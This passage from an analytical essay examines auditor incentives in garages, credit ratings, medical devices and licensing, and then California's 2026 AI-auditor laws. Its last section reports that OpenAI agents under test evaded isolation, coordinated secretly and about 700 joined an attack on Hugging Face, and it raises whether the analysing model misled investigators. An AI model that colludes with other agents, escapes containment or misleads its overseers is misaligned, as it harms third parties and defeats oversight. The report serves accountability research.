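Two of the other checks are less clear-cut than the paper suggests. In one, Bennett and colleagues compared ordinary garages with ones that test only their own organisation's vehicles, which have no customers to lose. As expected, nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at these fleet-only garages. But the estimates imply that each neighbour lowered their pass rates by about 0.8 points, which competition cannot explain. Something else about crowded locations must affect the results, at least for fleet vehicles.

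Pass rates at new garages rose by about 0.29 points for each rival within two city blocks, compared with 0.07 at established garages, and the paper also describes new garages as leading a race to the bottom. But among garages with no rivals that close, new ones had a pass rate nearly a full point lower than established ones. On these estimates, a new garage is more lenient than an established one only when it has more than four rivals within two blocks, and the average garage had 1.6.

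New garages were lenient mainly where customers had other garages to go to. Pressure from customers, the *S* in the condition, fits this pattern better than the value of a licence, *V*. About 40 per cent of new garages closed within a year and another 34 per cent in the following year, so their *V* was small, and if only *V* mattered, they would have been lenient everywhere.

Bennett and colleagues say their results do not definitively prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open. They estimate that without nearby competition, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years, which is only about 2 per cent of the failures the garages recorded. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older test that was easier to cheat, estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed.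 If cheating on the newer test is anywhere near that common, most of it has little to do with how many rivals are nearby.

### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of American corporate bonds until Fitch expanded through a series of mergers. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how the two older agencies reacted.

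Becker and Milbourn found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch's market share grew. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share raised company ratings by 0.19 steps on average, equivalent to a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. In comparisons of the same companies over time, adjusted for their finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. For individual bonds, it was about one bond in 17.

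The ratings also became less informative. In one estimate, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely as those with good ratings to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. This matters more than the upgrades, because investors could in principle adjust for inflated ratings but cannot recover information the agency never gathered.

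Shopping for ratings is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds whether or not the company pays. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the agencies' future profits, and so reduced the reward for protecting their reputations. If so, this is the best evidence available that *V* affects the quality of an auditor's work.

Bae, Kang and Wang later challenged Becker and Milbourn's work in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015). They re-examined Fitch's market share with more attention to unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between that share and ratings. Their result concerns the level of ratings, so it challenges Becker and Milbourn's finding on defaults less directly.

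The evidence from government ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after a fourth agency, DBRS, gained share. It also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition can help. Becker and Milbourn mention a study in which the arrival of a second agency made insurance companies' ratings more informative. A monopolist has reasons of its own to put in little effort, since nobody can compare its work with a competitor's.

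### The approved body behind PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical material it had declared. Several hundred thousand women around the world received its implants. European law requires manufacturers of such products to hire a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to check medical devices. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company.

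According to the facts before the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's design file and quality system and made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. It never examined PIP's business records, which might have revealed how little medical silicone the company was buying, and never ordered a test of the implants. PIP hid the industrial silicone when the inspectors came. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and the authorities stopped sales.

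The European court held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a product may break the rules. The court also held that national law governs whether patients can claim damages.

National courts then reached different decisions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the patient's claim in that case, but in 2020 it accepted in another case that a notified body can be liable to patients. A commercial court in Toulon found against TÜV Rheinland in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court set that reversal aside in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

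Some of the women received money during the litigation. In 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about 20,000 claimants a provisional €3,000 each, or €60m in all. Others were less successful, as PIP went into liquidation and its insurance covered only harm in France. A court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

Liability therefore came, but very late. At the 10 per cent interest rate used in the earlier examples, a euro of damages in 2021 is worth about 11 cents to a company deciding in 1998 how carefully to inspect. The threat of losing approval also proved weak, since TÜV Rheinland is still a notified body for medical devices.

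The European Union responded mainly by raising the chance of catching dishonest manufacturers. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test product samples. These rules make a notified body more diligent only if someone also checks that it did the visits and tests properly.

### Arthur Andersen's collapse

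Arthur Andersen earned $52m from Enron in 2000, slightly more than half of it for non-audit work. That was about half a per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron mattered far more to the Houston office that audited it.

Andersen then lost its business within months. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002 with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, clients left, a jury convicted it in June, and it gave up auditing public companies in August. So *V* can disappear quickly. But the charge was for destroying documents, not poor auditing, and most of the clients had decided to leave before the verdict. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, after the firm had already collapsed.

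A penalty like that is a poor guide for other auditors, because it depended so little on how carefully anyone had audited. It punished thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron. It also made the next such case harder to bring. When KPMG, one of the four remaining large firms, admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456m and promised to drop the charges if the firm met the settlement's terms. Many observers thought they settled partly for fear of leaving only three large firms. The condition's *w*, the chance that the authority actually revokes a licence, had fallen.

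### How seldom licensing bodies act

Most licensed people are never prosecuted, and any threat to their licence comes from a licensing board. A 2011 analysis by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, examined how boards respond when someone else has already found a problem. It covered 10,672 doctors whose hospitals had restricted or withdrawn their right to practise there. State medical boards had taken no action against 55 per cent of them.

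Some of these restrictions may have been minor, and hospitals may have dealt with others adequately. Even so, the problems had been detected in every case, and in more than half the licence was never in danger. The legal scholar Rebecca Haw Allensworth, who spent years attending board meetings for *The Licensing Racket* (2025), describes licensing boards that are keener to pursue unlicensed competitors than to discipline licence holders for bad work. Members of the profession usually hold most of the seats on these boards.

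New York's motor vehicle department appears stricter, but in 2010 it revoked the licences of only about 0.6 per cent of the garages in Bennett and colleagues' data. They report that it conducted nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of garages that year, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. If one garage in ten cheats, roughly what an undercover programme in Salt Lake City found in 2001, and New York revokes only cheats' licences, a cheat has a 6 per cent chance of losing its licence each year. For that risk alone to deter cheating, the licence would have to be worth about 19 times what the garage gains from a year of false passes.

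### Better evidence for detection than for penalties

Of the three things an authority can increase, the detection probability *q* has the strongest evidence. Auditors open to inspection did better work than similar auditors whose governments kept inspectors out. Weak firms left the market when inspections began, and the effect of competition on garages disappeared for cars on which cheating was harder. The back-checks in Gujarat support the same conclusion. Each result has its own weakness, but they come from different trades and countries, so a single alternative explanation is unlikely to account for them all.

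The evidence for *V* is weaker. Becker and Milbourn's results fit the idea that auditors protect a valuable future, but other researchers dispute part of them, and the record of licensing boards suggests that many practitioners have little reason to worry about losing theirs. There is no direct test of *B*. The indirect evidence comes from studies of liability, which found no visible effect, an ambiguous one and, for Dodd-Frank, a harmful one.

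Every study of inspection covered here concerns auditors who had a profitable practice at stake. These studies do not show that inspection is sufficient on its own, because catching an auditor has no effect if the auditor has nothing to lose.

Cases such as PIP and Andersen show how checks fail in detail that averages cannot provide, but they do not show how often checks fail. People investigate an auditor after a disaster, so the record omits careless audits that happened to do no harm and includes some diligent ones that were followed by disaster through bad luck. A single case also cannot show what a different rule would have achieved. An unannounced visit might have caught PIP in 2001, or PIP might have kept its industrial silicone in a different building.

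## Rules for licensing AI auditors, enacted and proposed

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling certain audits. SB 813 creates an official title, independent verification organization (IVO), for auditors who can show particular expertise. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, no other American state had regulated who may conduct AI audits, and neither law requires AI companies to be audited.

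California therefore has registration and certification for AI auditors but not yet licensing, which a state report recommended in November 2026.

The condition δ*q*(*wV* + *B*) ≥ Δ*c* + *S* can be used to judge such rules by their effect on detection (*q*), the threat to an auditor's status (*wV*), any bond (*B*) and the value of pleasing the client (*S*).

The table compares the Californian laws with the European Union's AI Act. Article 31 of the Act sets requirements for notified bodies, the organisations that assess some AI systems before companies may sell them in Europe.

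| Feature | AB 1405 register | SB 813 title | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry standard | Supplying information and paying a fee | Expertise, qualified staff and independence, under criteria the state has still to write | A national authority assesses competence and independence |
| Checks on work | Possible investigation after a complaint | Yearly report by the IVO on its methods and funding | Monitoring by the national authority |
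| Loss of status | Removal from the register, after a chance to put things right | Suspension or loss of the title | Suspension or withdrawal of approval |
| Bond or insurance | None | None | Liability insurance, unless the state bears the liability |
| Who normally chooses and pays | The AI company | The AI company, but payment may not depend on the result | The AI company |

### A register without an examination

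From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with California's Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). These are audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of their compliance would probably count, but a voluntary test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon might not.

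Auditors who register give their contact details, the laws they audit against, any certifications they hold and a description of up to 500 words. They also supply an operating procedure that names the standards they use, but they do not sit an examination. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary knowledge and skills, but nobody has to confirm this before the team starts work. The agency may later make the rules stricter, without a new law, by adding professional standards on competence and independence.

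The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of the bill. According to Citizen Portal's account of a committee hearing, the Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, called it premature because AI auditing had no objective standards or professional frameworks for judging auditors. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and distrust.

The final law only partly addresses this. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". They must also show their registration number in all their advertising, while the statement that registration is not an endorsement has to appear only on the agency's website. Some customers will probably take the number as a mark of quality. But Bennett's argument supports writing better standards as much as it supports having no register, and a public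 list at least lets people see whom to report.

### Who would complain about a lenient audit

The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of a violation. AB 1405 does not provide for routine inspections like those of American company audits, so *q* depends largely on whether anyone reports a violation.

The audited firm's managers are best placed to complain, because they receive the auditor's report. The law does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the agency. Managers are more likely to resent a strict auditor than a lenient one, so complaints could be aimed at the wrong auditors. Members of the public may also report misconduct, but few will have seen an audit.

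That leaves the auditor's own staff, who know how long the work really took. AB 1405 forbids auditors to stop employees from reporting violations or to retaliate against those who do. This is probably the law's most useful provision for detecting careless work, but loyalty and the fear of ending their careers in a small field discourage employees from reporting. Suppose one careless audit in 50 leads to a complaint and half of those complaints lead to removal. Then *q* is 0.01, and an auditor that saves $0.7m by being careless would need $77m at stake to be deterred.

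The law requires the records that an inspector would need. An audit report must state its limits, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. The auditor must also sign a statement that it followed the law, and keep the documents behind its results for at least ten years. Covered audits concern controls and processes, which leave records, so inspectors could check them more easily than an open-ended search for a rare fault. A later law could send inspectors to read these files, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does with company audits.

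### Removal after a chance to put things right

Under AB 1405, any violation is grounds for removing an auditor from the register and referring the case to the state's Attorney General or another enforcement body. AB 1405 sets no fine and requires no bond or insurance, so *B* is zero unless another law makes the auditor liable for damages.

Before removing an auditor, the agency has to give notice and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal. A chance to cure is sensible for an out-of-date address, but it could ruin the deterrent against skipped work. If an auditor could cure a careless audit by running the missing tests once caught, it would lose only the $0.7m it had saved. With *q* at 0.2, the present value of that expected cost is about $127,000, which leaves an average gain of $573,000 from carelessness. Making a place on the register more valuable would not deter carelessness,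 because the auditor would never risk losing its place. The agency sets the procedure, so it could bar auditors from curing deliberately skipped work.

AB 1405 also sets no minimum period before a removed auditor may register again, and it does not stop the same people from registering a new company. Klein and Leffler's account of reputation assumed that a cheat could not return under a new name, so the agency's regulations would have to prevent this for the account to apply.

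If removal did last, it could be a serious penalty, because the auditor could no longer sell any covered audits. Another new law, SB 1119, requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. If these count as covered audits, an auditor could have both chatbot companies and frontier developers as clients. It would then lose more business if it were caught and removed, and it would have less reason to fear annoying any one client. Chatbot audits should also be easier to check, because a second auditor can repeat a conversation with the chatbot instead of waiting for a disaster to reveal a poor audit.

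### Paid by the company under audit

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has said that evaluators' contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Her law nevertheless provides that reasonable pay for an audit is not by itself a prohibited interest. Banning such payments would have required another source of money, which AB 1405 does not create.

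The law reduces *S* in other ways. An auditor may not examine a system or process that it helped to design or run. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the matter under audit as an employee of the audited firm.

The final text is weaker on later jobs. Earlier drafts barred an auditor from taking a job with an audited firm for 12 months after the audit, but the final restriction applies only while a person is working on the audit. Someone could therefore sign a clean report and apply for a job at the AI company a few days later. When *q* is 0.2, every $100,000 that the prospect of such a job is worth to the auditor adds $550,000 to the amount it must have at stake. However, the job would benefit an individual employee, while the auditing company risks losing its place on the register.

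### Special treatment for accountants

A licensed accountant or accounting firm counts as meeting AB 1405's rules on independence and report contents if it follows its profession's standards. The independence rules include the rule on the team's skills. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

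Accountants may have far more to lose than specialist evaluators, because a serious finding could endanger a licence that covers all their other work. Suppose an accounting firm's future profits from company audits are worth $20m today. With *q* at 0.2, the expected loss of those profits outweighs a saving of $0.7m as long as the board revokes the licence in at least 18 per cent of proven cases. But a board of accountancy seems unlikely to close a firm's whole practice over one careless AI audit, given how seldom medical boards act on problems that hospitals have already found.

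The arrangement spares accountants from following two sets of rules. It may also give them an advantage over specialists who know much more about AI, because the accountants' professional code requires competence in general terms and was not written for testing AI models.

### A title worth only the difference it makes

SB 813 deals with expertise more directly. Under the final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), auditors may apply for the IVO title by showing their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they can assess the risks of an AI system, employ people with enough technical expertise and manage conflicts of interest. Auditors can still work without the title.

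The grounds for suspending or ending an IVO's designation are broad. They include departing from appropriate standards, misrepresenting facts in an audit report, keeping poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. A careless audit could fall under several of these. But each IVO's required annual report covers its methods, governance and funding, and need not describe any audit in enough detail to reveal skipped work.

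Losing the title would also hurt an auditor much less than losing a licence. An IVO that lost the title could continue as an ordinary registered auditor, so the title is worth only the extra profit it brings. If clients pay $50,000 more per audit for it and the auditor does one audit a year, the title is worth $0.5m today. A one-in-five chance of losing it costs $0.1m on average, a seventh of the effort saving. Svorny's objection that certification leaves practitioners with too little to lose applies well here.

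SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result, though the company can still hire a different IVO the following year.

The law also involves audited firms in writing the rules. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it may consult auditors and existing IVOs. They know more about testing AI than a state agency does, but AI companies may prefer undemanding criteria, and established IVOs may prefer criteria that newcomers cannot meet. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have given the work to a new state commission with two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and one for safety well above the legal minimum. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two sets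 of standards.

### What a clean report is worth in court

AI companies may want an audit even though neither law requires one. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but not conclusive.

Liability can make an AI company want a diligent audit, as clients do in Shapiro's model. In the earlier example of a $1bn disaster, a company liable for all the damage saves $3m on average by spending another $0.7m on diligence. If any clean report, however careless, defeated half of the claims against the company, diligence would still save it $1.5m. If such a report defeated more than about 77 per cent of the claims, diligence would cost more than it saved. If it defeated all of them, the company would have no financial reason to pay for diligence.

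The wording of SB 813 avoids that extreme. Its effect will depend on whether judges and juries examine how the auditor worked or only check that an audit took place. If courts examined the auditor's files closely, companies would have another reason to hire careful auditors.

A thorough audit also carries a legal risk for the company. If the audit finds a fault that the company does not fix, an opponent in a lawsuit may use the report as evidence. A company that does not intend to fix much therefore has a reason to choose a less thorough auditor.

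### Earlier dates for the register and the title

Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom of California brought some of their deadlines forward in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order requires the agency to publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and to open the auditor register by 1 December 2027, thirteen months before the deadline in AB 1405.

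The order keeps 1 January 2029 as the date of the ban on unregistered auditors, so registration will be voluntary for 13 months. Those who register early will mostly be auditors who expect to gain from it, so the first list may provide little information about those who choose not to register.

The order also asked the agency to consult experts on whether large developers should have to host IVOs on site, and whether IVOs should verify the safety documents those developers file. Another question was whether to require a "kill switch" for advanced models and have an IVO regularly confirm that it works. That test would be one of the easier IVO tasks to check, because a second auditor could repeat the shutdown.

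### The proposal to license auditors

The agency responded on 18 November 2026 with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout the training, development and deployment of their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of any that lacked enough independence or technical expertise.

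If testing by licensed auditors were compulsory, an IVO's status would be far more valuable than a voluntary title. Compulsory testing would also bring in companies that want only the document, and a licence is least likely to be enough for those clients.

The grounds for revocation that CalMatters describes do not include carelessness. An independent, highly expert auditor can still stop work on an audit after three days. For the licence to deter this, the legislature would have to make careless work a ground for revocation and pay someone to look for it.

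The threat of revocation may also be weak at first, because few organisations are likely to qualify and the state could hardly do without any of them. Until more qualify, the state would need to require a bond or use milder penalties.

### On-site evaluators and the choice of auditor

Several supporters of the report favour putting evaluators inside AI companies. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, praises its call for mandatory embedded evaluators. Evaluators who work on site should see more and spend less time obtaining access, so diligent audits should take less effort. But an evaluator with a large team at one developer may come to depend on that developer for most of its income.

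The earlier calculation about client numbers shows that, with *q* at 0.2, future profits could not keep an auditor with five or fewer equal clients honest at any fee. An embedded evaluator might have only one client. Suppose that client pays $1.2m a year for work that costs $1.0m, and that the evaluator expects to lose the contract if it reports honestly. The table shows the bond that would make diligence worthwhile under different rules.

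| Who chooses the evaluator | Chance of detecting careless work | Chance of revocation once detected | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 20% | 100% | $12.65m |
| The developer | 40% | 100% | $5.2m |
| The state | 20% | 30% | $3.19m |
| The state | 20% | 100% | $1.65m |
| The state | 40% | 100% | None |

The last three rows assume that the evaluator will keep getting work of the same value from the state and has no other reason to please the developer. With these numbers, state assignment lowers the required bond more than doubling the detection probability does, and the two together make a bond unnecessary.

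The November report recommends considering state assignment of auditors but, as Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted, explicitly leaves the legislature to decide who pays and who selects the auditor. Bullock, who praised the report, took this as an encouraging sign. Leaving these choices open does avoid committing to a poor arrangement too early, but they matter so much that nobody can yet predict whether the licence would work.

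Assignment would remove a pressure that some evaluators already feel. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit evaluator, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

Assigning evaluators entirely at random could send one to a system it does not understand, while officials who chose evaluators individually could favour those who caused the least trouble. The state would do better to draw at random from a list of evaluators qualified for each kind of audit, giving better odds to those who did well in back-checks.

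Losing a client would also matter less to an auditor that had more of them. Governor of California quotes AVERI, a non-profit that promotes third-party audits of advanced AI, which agrees with the report that a company that spends heavily on AI research should count as a large frontier developer whatever its revenue. AVERI's concern is oversight of those companies, but the change would also give each auditor more clients.

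### A charge on audit fees

The November report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. A percentage surcharge would add the most to the price of thorough audits. At 10 per cent, it would add $100,000 to a $1.0m audit and $30,000 to a $0.3m one, so companies would save another $70,000 by choosing the cheaper audit.

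A flat charge on each large developer could raise the same amount of money without penalising diligence. The state could also spend some of that money on inspecting auditors. CalCompute might help indirectly if evaluators ran their tests on its computers.

### Insurance for European notified bodies

Of the rules compared here, only the EU AI Act requires auditors to carry insurance. Its auditors, called notified bodies, must have appropriate liability insurance unless their member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessments itself. They must also be independent of the companies they assess and may not consult for them.

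The Act does not set an amount of cover, and the amount determines whether insurance can influence effort. In the example of the $1bn disaster, even an insurer that could see effort perfectly would have reason to charge a careless auditor only $15,000 more for a $5m policy. The policy would have to cover about $233m before the extra premium equalled the $0.7m the auditor saves by being careless.

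Insurance may work better for the systems that notified bodies mostly examine, which include certain biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment. A fault in these systems may cause many smaller harms, so insurers can learn from frequent claims and raise an auditor's premium accordingly. The EU AI Act does not require notified bodies to assess general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

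A company that needs a notified body can normally choose one, but a public authority assesses some biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities. When the company cannot choose its assessor, the assessor cannot hope for repeat business. But a public assessor also has no private licence to lose, so its diligence depends on the people who supervise it.

### Compulsory audits without a licence

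Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028 but does not license the auditors. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, California's 2025 law on advanced AI has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and New York.

Without a licence, the auditor has only its reputation and its own assets to lose. If most companies buy an audit because they have to, a reputation for strictness may be worth little, and one for speed may be worth more. But new auditors can enter the market freely, and annual audits will soon produce reports that researchers could compare. Illinois could learn a good deal by re-examining a random sample of these reports before deciding what a licence should require.

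California regulates auditors but does not generally require AI companies to hire them, so the most reluctant companies can go without. One advantage of voluntary audits, which Stahl and Strausz's theory predicts, is that people can learn something from a company's decision not to publish one.

At the federal level, AI company executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed a plan that relied on self-regulation, according to Mondaq. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Newsom calling for strong national rules instead. Self-regulation gives no outsider the power to take a careless auditor's licence or money, although an AI company that voluntarily hires an auditor may well want a careful one.

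### Who wants the rules

Rottenberg observed that requests for licensing usually come from practitioners. In AI auditing, they also come from others. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the signatories included a former OpenAI whistleblower. Nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations. In a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced AI models.

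None of these is necessarily a request to keep competitors out, since an evaluator can support standards because it fears losing work to someone who does less. But the people who know enough to write the standards may also profit from them, so their stated reasons are not enough to show whether a particular rule improves audits.

Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, sponsored SB 813. Fathom's Andrew Freedman called the November report a starting gun for action and expected disagreements over logistics, timing and costs. Anthropic's response was more cautious. Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer, found it encouraging that the report moved the discussion of independent evaluation forward, but did not commit the company to any particular way of licensing or paying evaluators.

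Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put independent verification into law. Legislators may introduce new bills from 7 December 2026.

### Who might be unable to enter

A register that requires no examination can still exclude auditors through its fees. AB 1405 caps the yearly fee at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. For an earlier version of the bill, the agency estimated that cost at $5m to $10m a year (Senate Committee on Appropriations, *AB 1405*, 2025). Fees that covered all of it would be $250,000 to $500,000 per auditor if 20 registered, and $25,000 to $50,000 if 200 did. The state may charge less than the full cost, but it must set the first fee without knowing how many auditors will register.

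An auditor that does one audit a year at a profit of $200,000 could not stay in business under a $250,000 yearly fee unless it raised its price. One that does ten audits would need to add only $25,000 to the price of each, so a flat fee can exclude small firms. It can also weaken the incentive to be diligent, because it reduces the future profits an auditor would lose if caught doing careless work. A fee based on revenue would be fairer to small firms.

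An IVO licence would probably cost more to obtain than a place on the register. Applicants would need technical staff, secure systems and, if the state required evaluators on site, enough people to station some at each developer. Security matters because a leak from an evaluator could be dangerous, but these requirements suit accounting firms and large consultancies better than the universities and non-profits that SB 813 expressly allows to apply. The state could license smaller groups for single tasks, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, and provide a secure facility for them to share. These groups could then run the tests they know best without raising money for an office at every AI company.

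## What is known about the diligence of AI audits

California's register of AI auditors will not open until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare licensed AI auditors with unlicensed ones. But outside evaluators already examine AI companies' systems, and some of their work shows what a careful audit requires, what makes evaluators hold back and how hard it would be to detect a careless audit. The best-documented example is METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

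### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why.

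They had planned to spend two days. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 agents' records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On the third visit OpenAI gave them a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. They learned only then that a term they had taken for a stage in the agents' project was the name of an agent that had organised much of it.

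A report written after two days could have been honest and still contained that mistake, and its readers could not have known. The investigators were able to correct it because OpenAI invited them back. An auditor's diligence therefore depends partly on the audited firm, which can prevent a willing auditor from finishing the audit.

The table shows who supplied what the investigation needed.

| Need | Supplier | Limits |
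|---|---|---|
| Staff | METR and Redwood Research | Three people, six days on site |
| Computing | OpenAI, which gave about $400,000 of free credits | OpenAI controlled how fast the investigators could use them, but raised the limit tenfold on request |
| Records | OpenAI | No direct access to OpenAI's own infrastructure |
| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers | They were busy with OpenAI's own investigation |
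| The model behind most of the agents | Nobody | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |
| Questions to answer | METR and OpenAI agreed on seven, one of them at OpenAI's request | They excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix the problem |

The investigation needed so much computing because the records were far too long for three people to read. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read them, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It also made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

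Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor, called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the field for using flawed tools to make up for a lack of human time. METR accepts much of this criticism but argues that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI.

The length of an audit report produced with software is weak evidence that the auditor was diligent. A careless auditor with the same software could also produce a thousand pages, and would save effort by not checking them.

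### Who pays for a careful audit

The $400,000 of computing would be 40 per cent of the budget for the $1.0m diligent audit in the earlier examples. METR would have saved nothing by using less, because the credits were free. Suppose computing makes up half of the $0.7m that an auditor normally saves by being careless. If the audited firm pays for the computing, the auditor saves only $0.35m by being careless, and the amount the auditor must have at stake falls from $3.85m to about $1.93m.

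But the firm can refuse to pay next time. If the hope of more free computing makes the firm's goodwill worth over $0.35m to the auditor, the gift does more harm than good. Credits from a public fund would reduce what auditors save by putting in less effort, without making them want to please the firm.

Auditors may also need to spend money on things that the firm considers unnecessary. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator said that to test some hacking skills responsibly, his team would have to buy information about software flaws that were still secret. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. An AI company dismissed his concern and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet. An auditor who tested only with published flaws would save that money, and a user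 of the audit report who did not know the field might not notice.

The organisations that do this work are small. CNBC (2026) reports that METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although it raised about $71m in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6m in total contributions in 2024. METR takes no payment for assessing AI companies' risks, but the companies give it access and computing resources.

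Anthropic has chosen a more conventional arrangement for some of its outside evaluation. It is paying the consultancy Accenture to place employees of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, inside Anthropic. Anthropic wrote on its blog that there is no settled system for funding such work, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. For now, Accenture has a fee it could lose, unlike METR, so it would be useful to compare their reports on the same models.

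### Keeping the developer's goodwill

An evaluator that takes no fee still has reasons to please the company. CalMatters reported that a METR employee described this "soft pressure" to California senators, and METR's work on the Hugging Face attack is an example of it. METR disclosed that its investigators knew a serious incident report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

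METR stands by its conclusions, and an auditor that wanted to hide its bias would probably not have written this down. But readers cannot tell which judgements changed, or by how much.

The earlier invented breakdown of *S*, the value of pleasing a client, attributed only $0.2m of the $2m to continued access. For METR, access may make up nearly all of *S*, because METR could not do this kind of work without access. Pooled fees and bans on consulting would therefore change little for such an evaluator. State assignment, which California's November report recommends considering, would help more if it came with a legal right of entry.

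OpenAI could also redact anything in the public report that was not already known publicly, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. METR stated on the public report's first page that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can hold METR to that statement if the redacted material ever becomes public.

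Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that other evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She did not name them, and she wrote a law on auditors, so her account does not show how common the fear is. It does suggest that evaluators beyond METR worry about losing access.

These accounts are about what evaluators feel able to report, and none shows an evaluator dropping a finding or skipping a test.

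### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on the audited firm's staff to explain its records. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. One of the two, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that someone at OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing.

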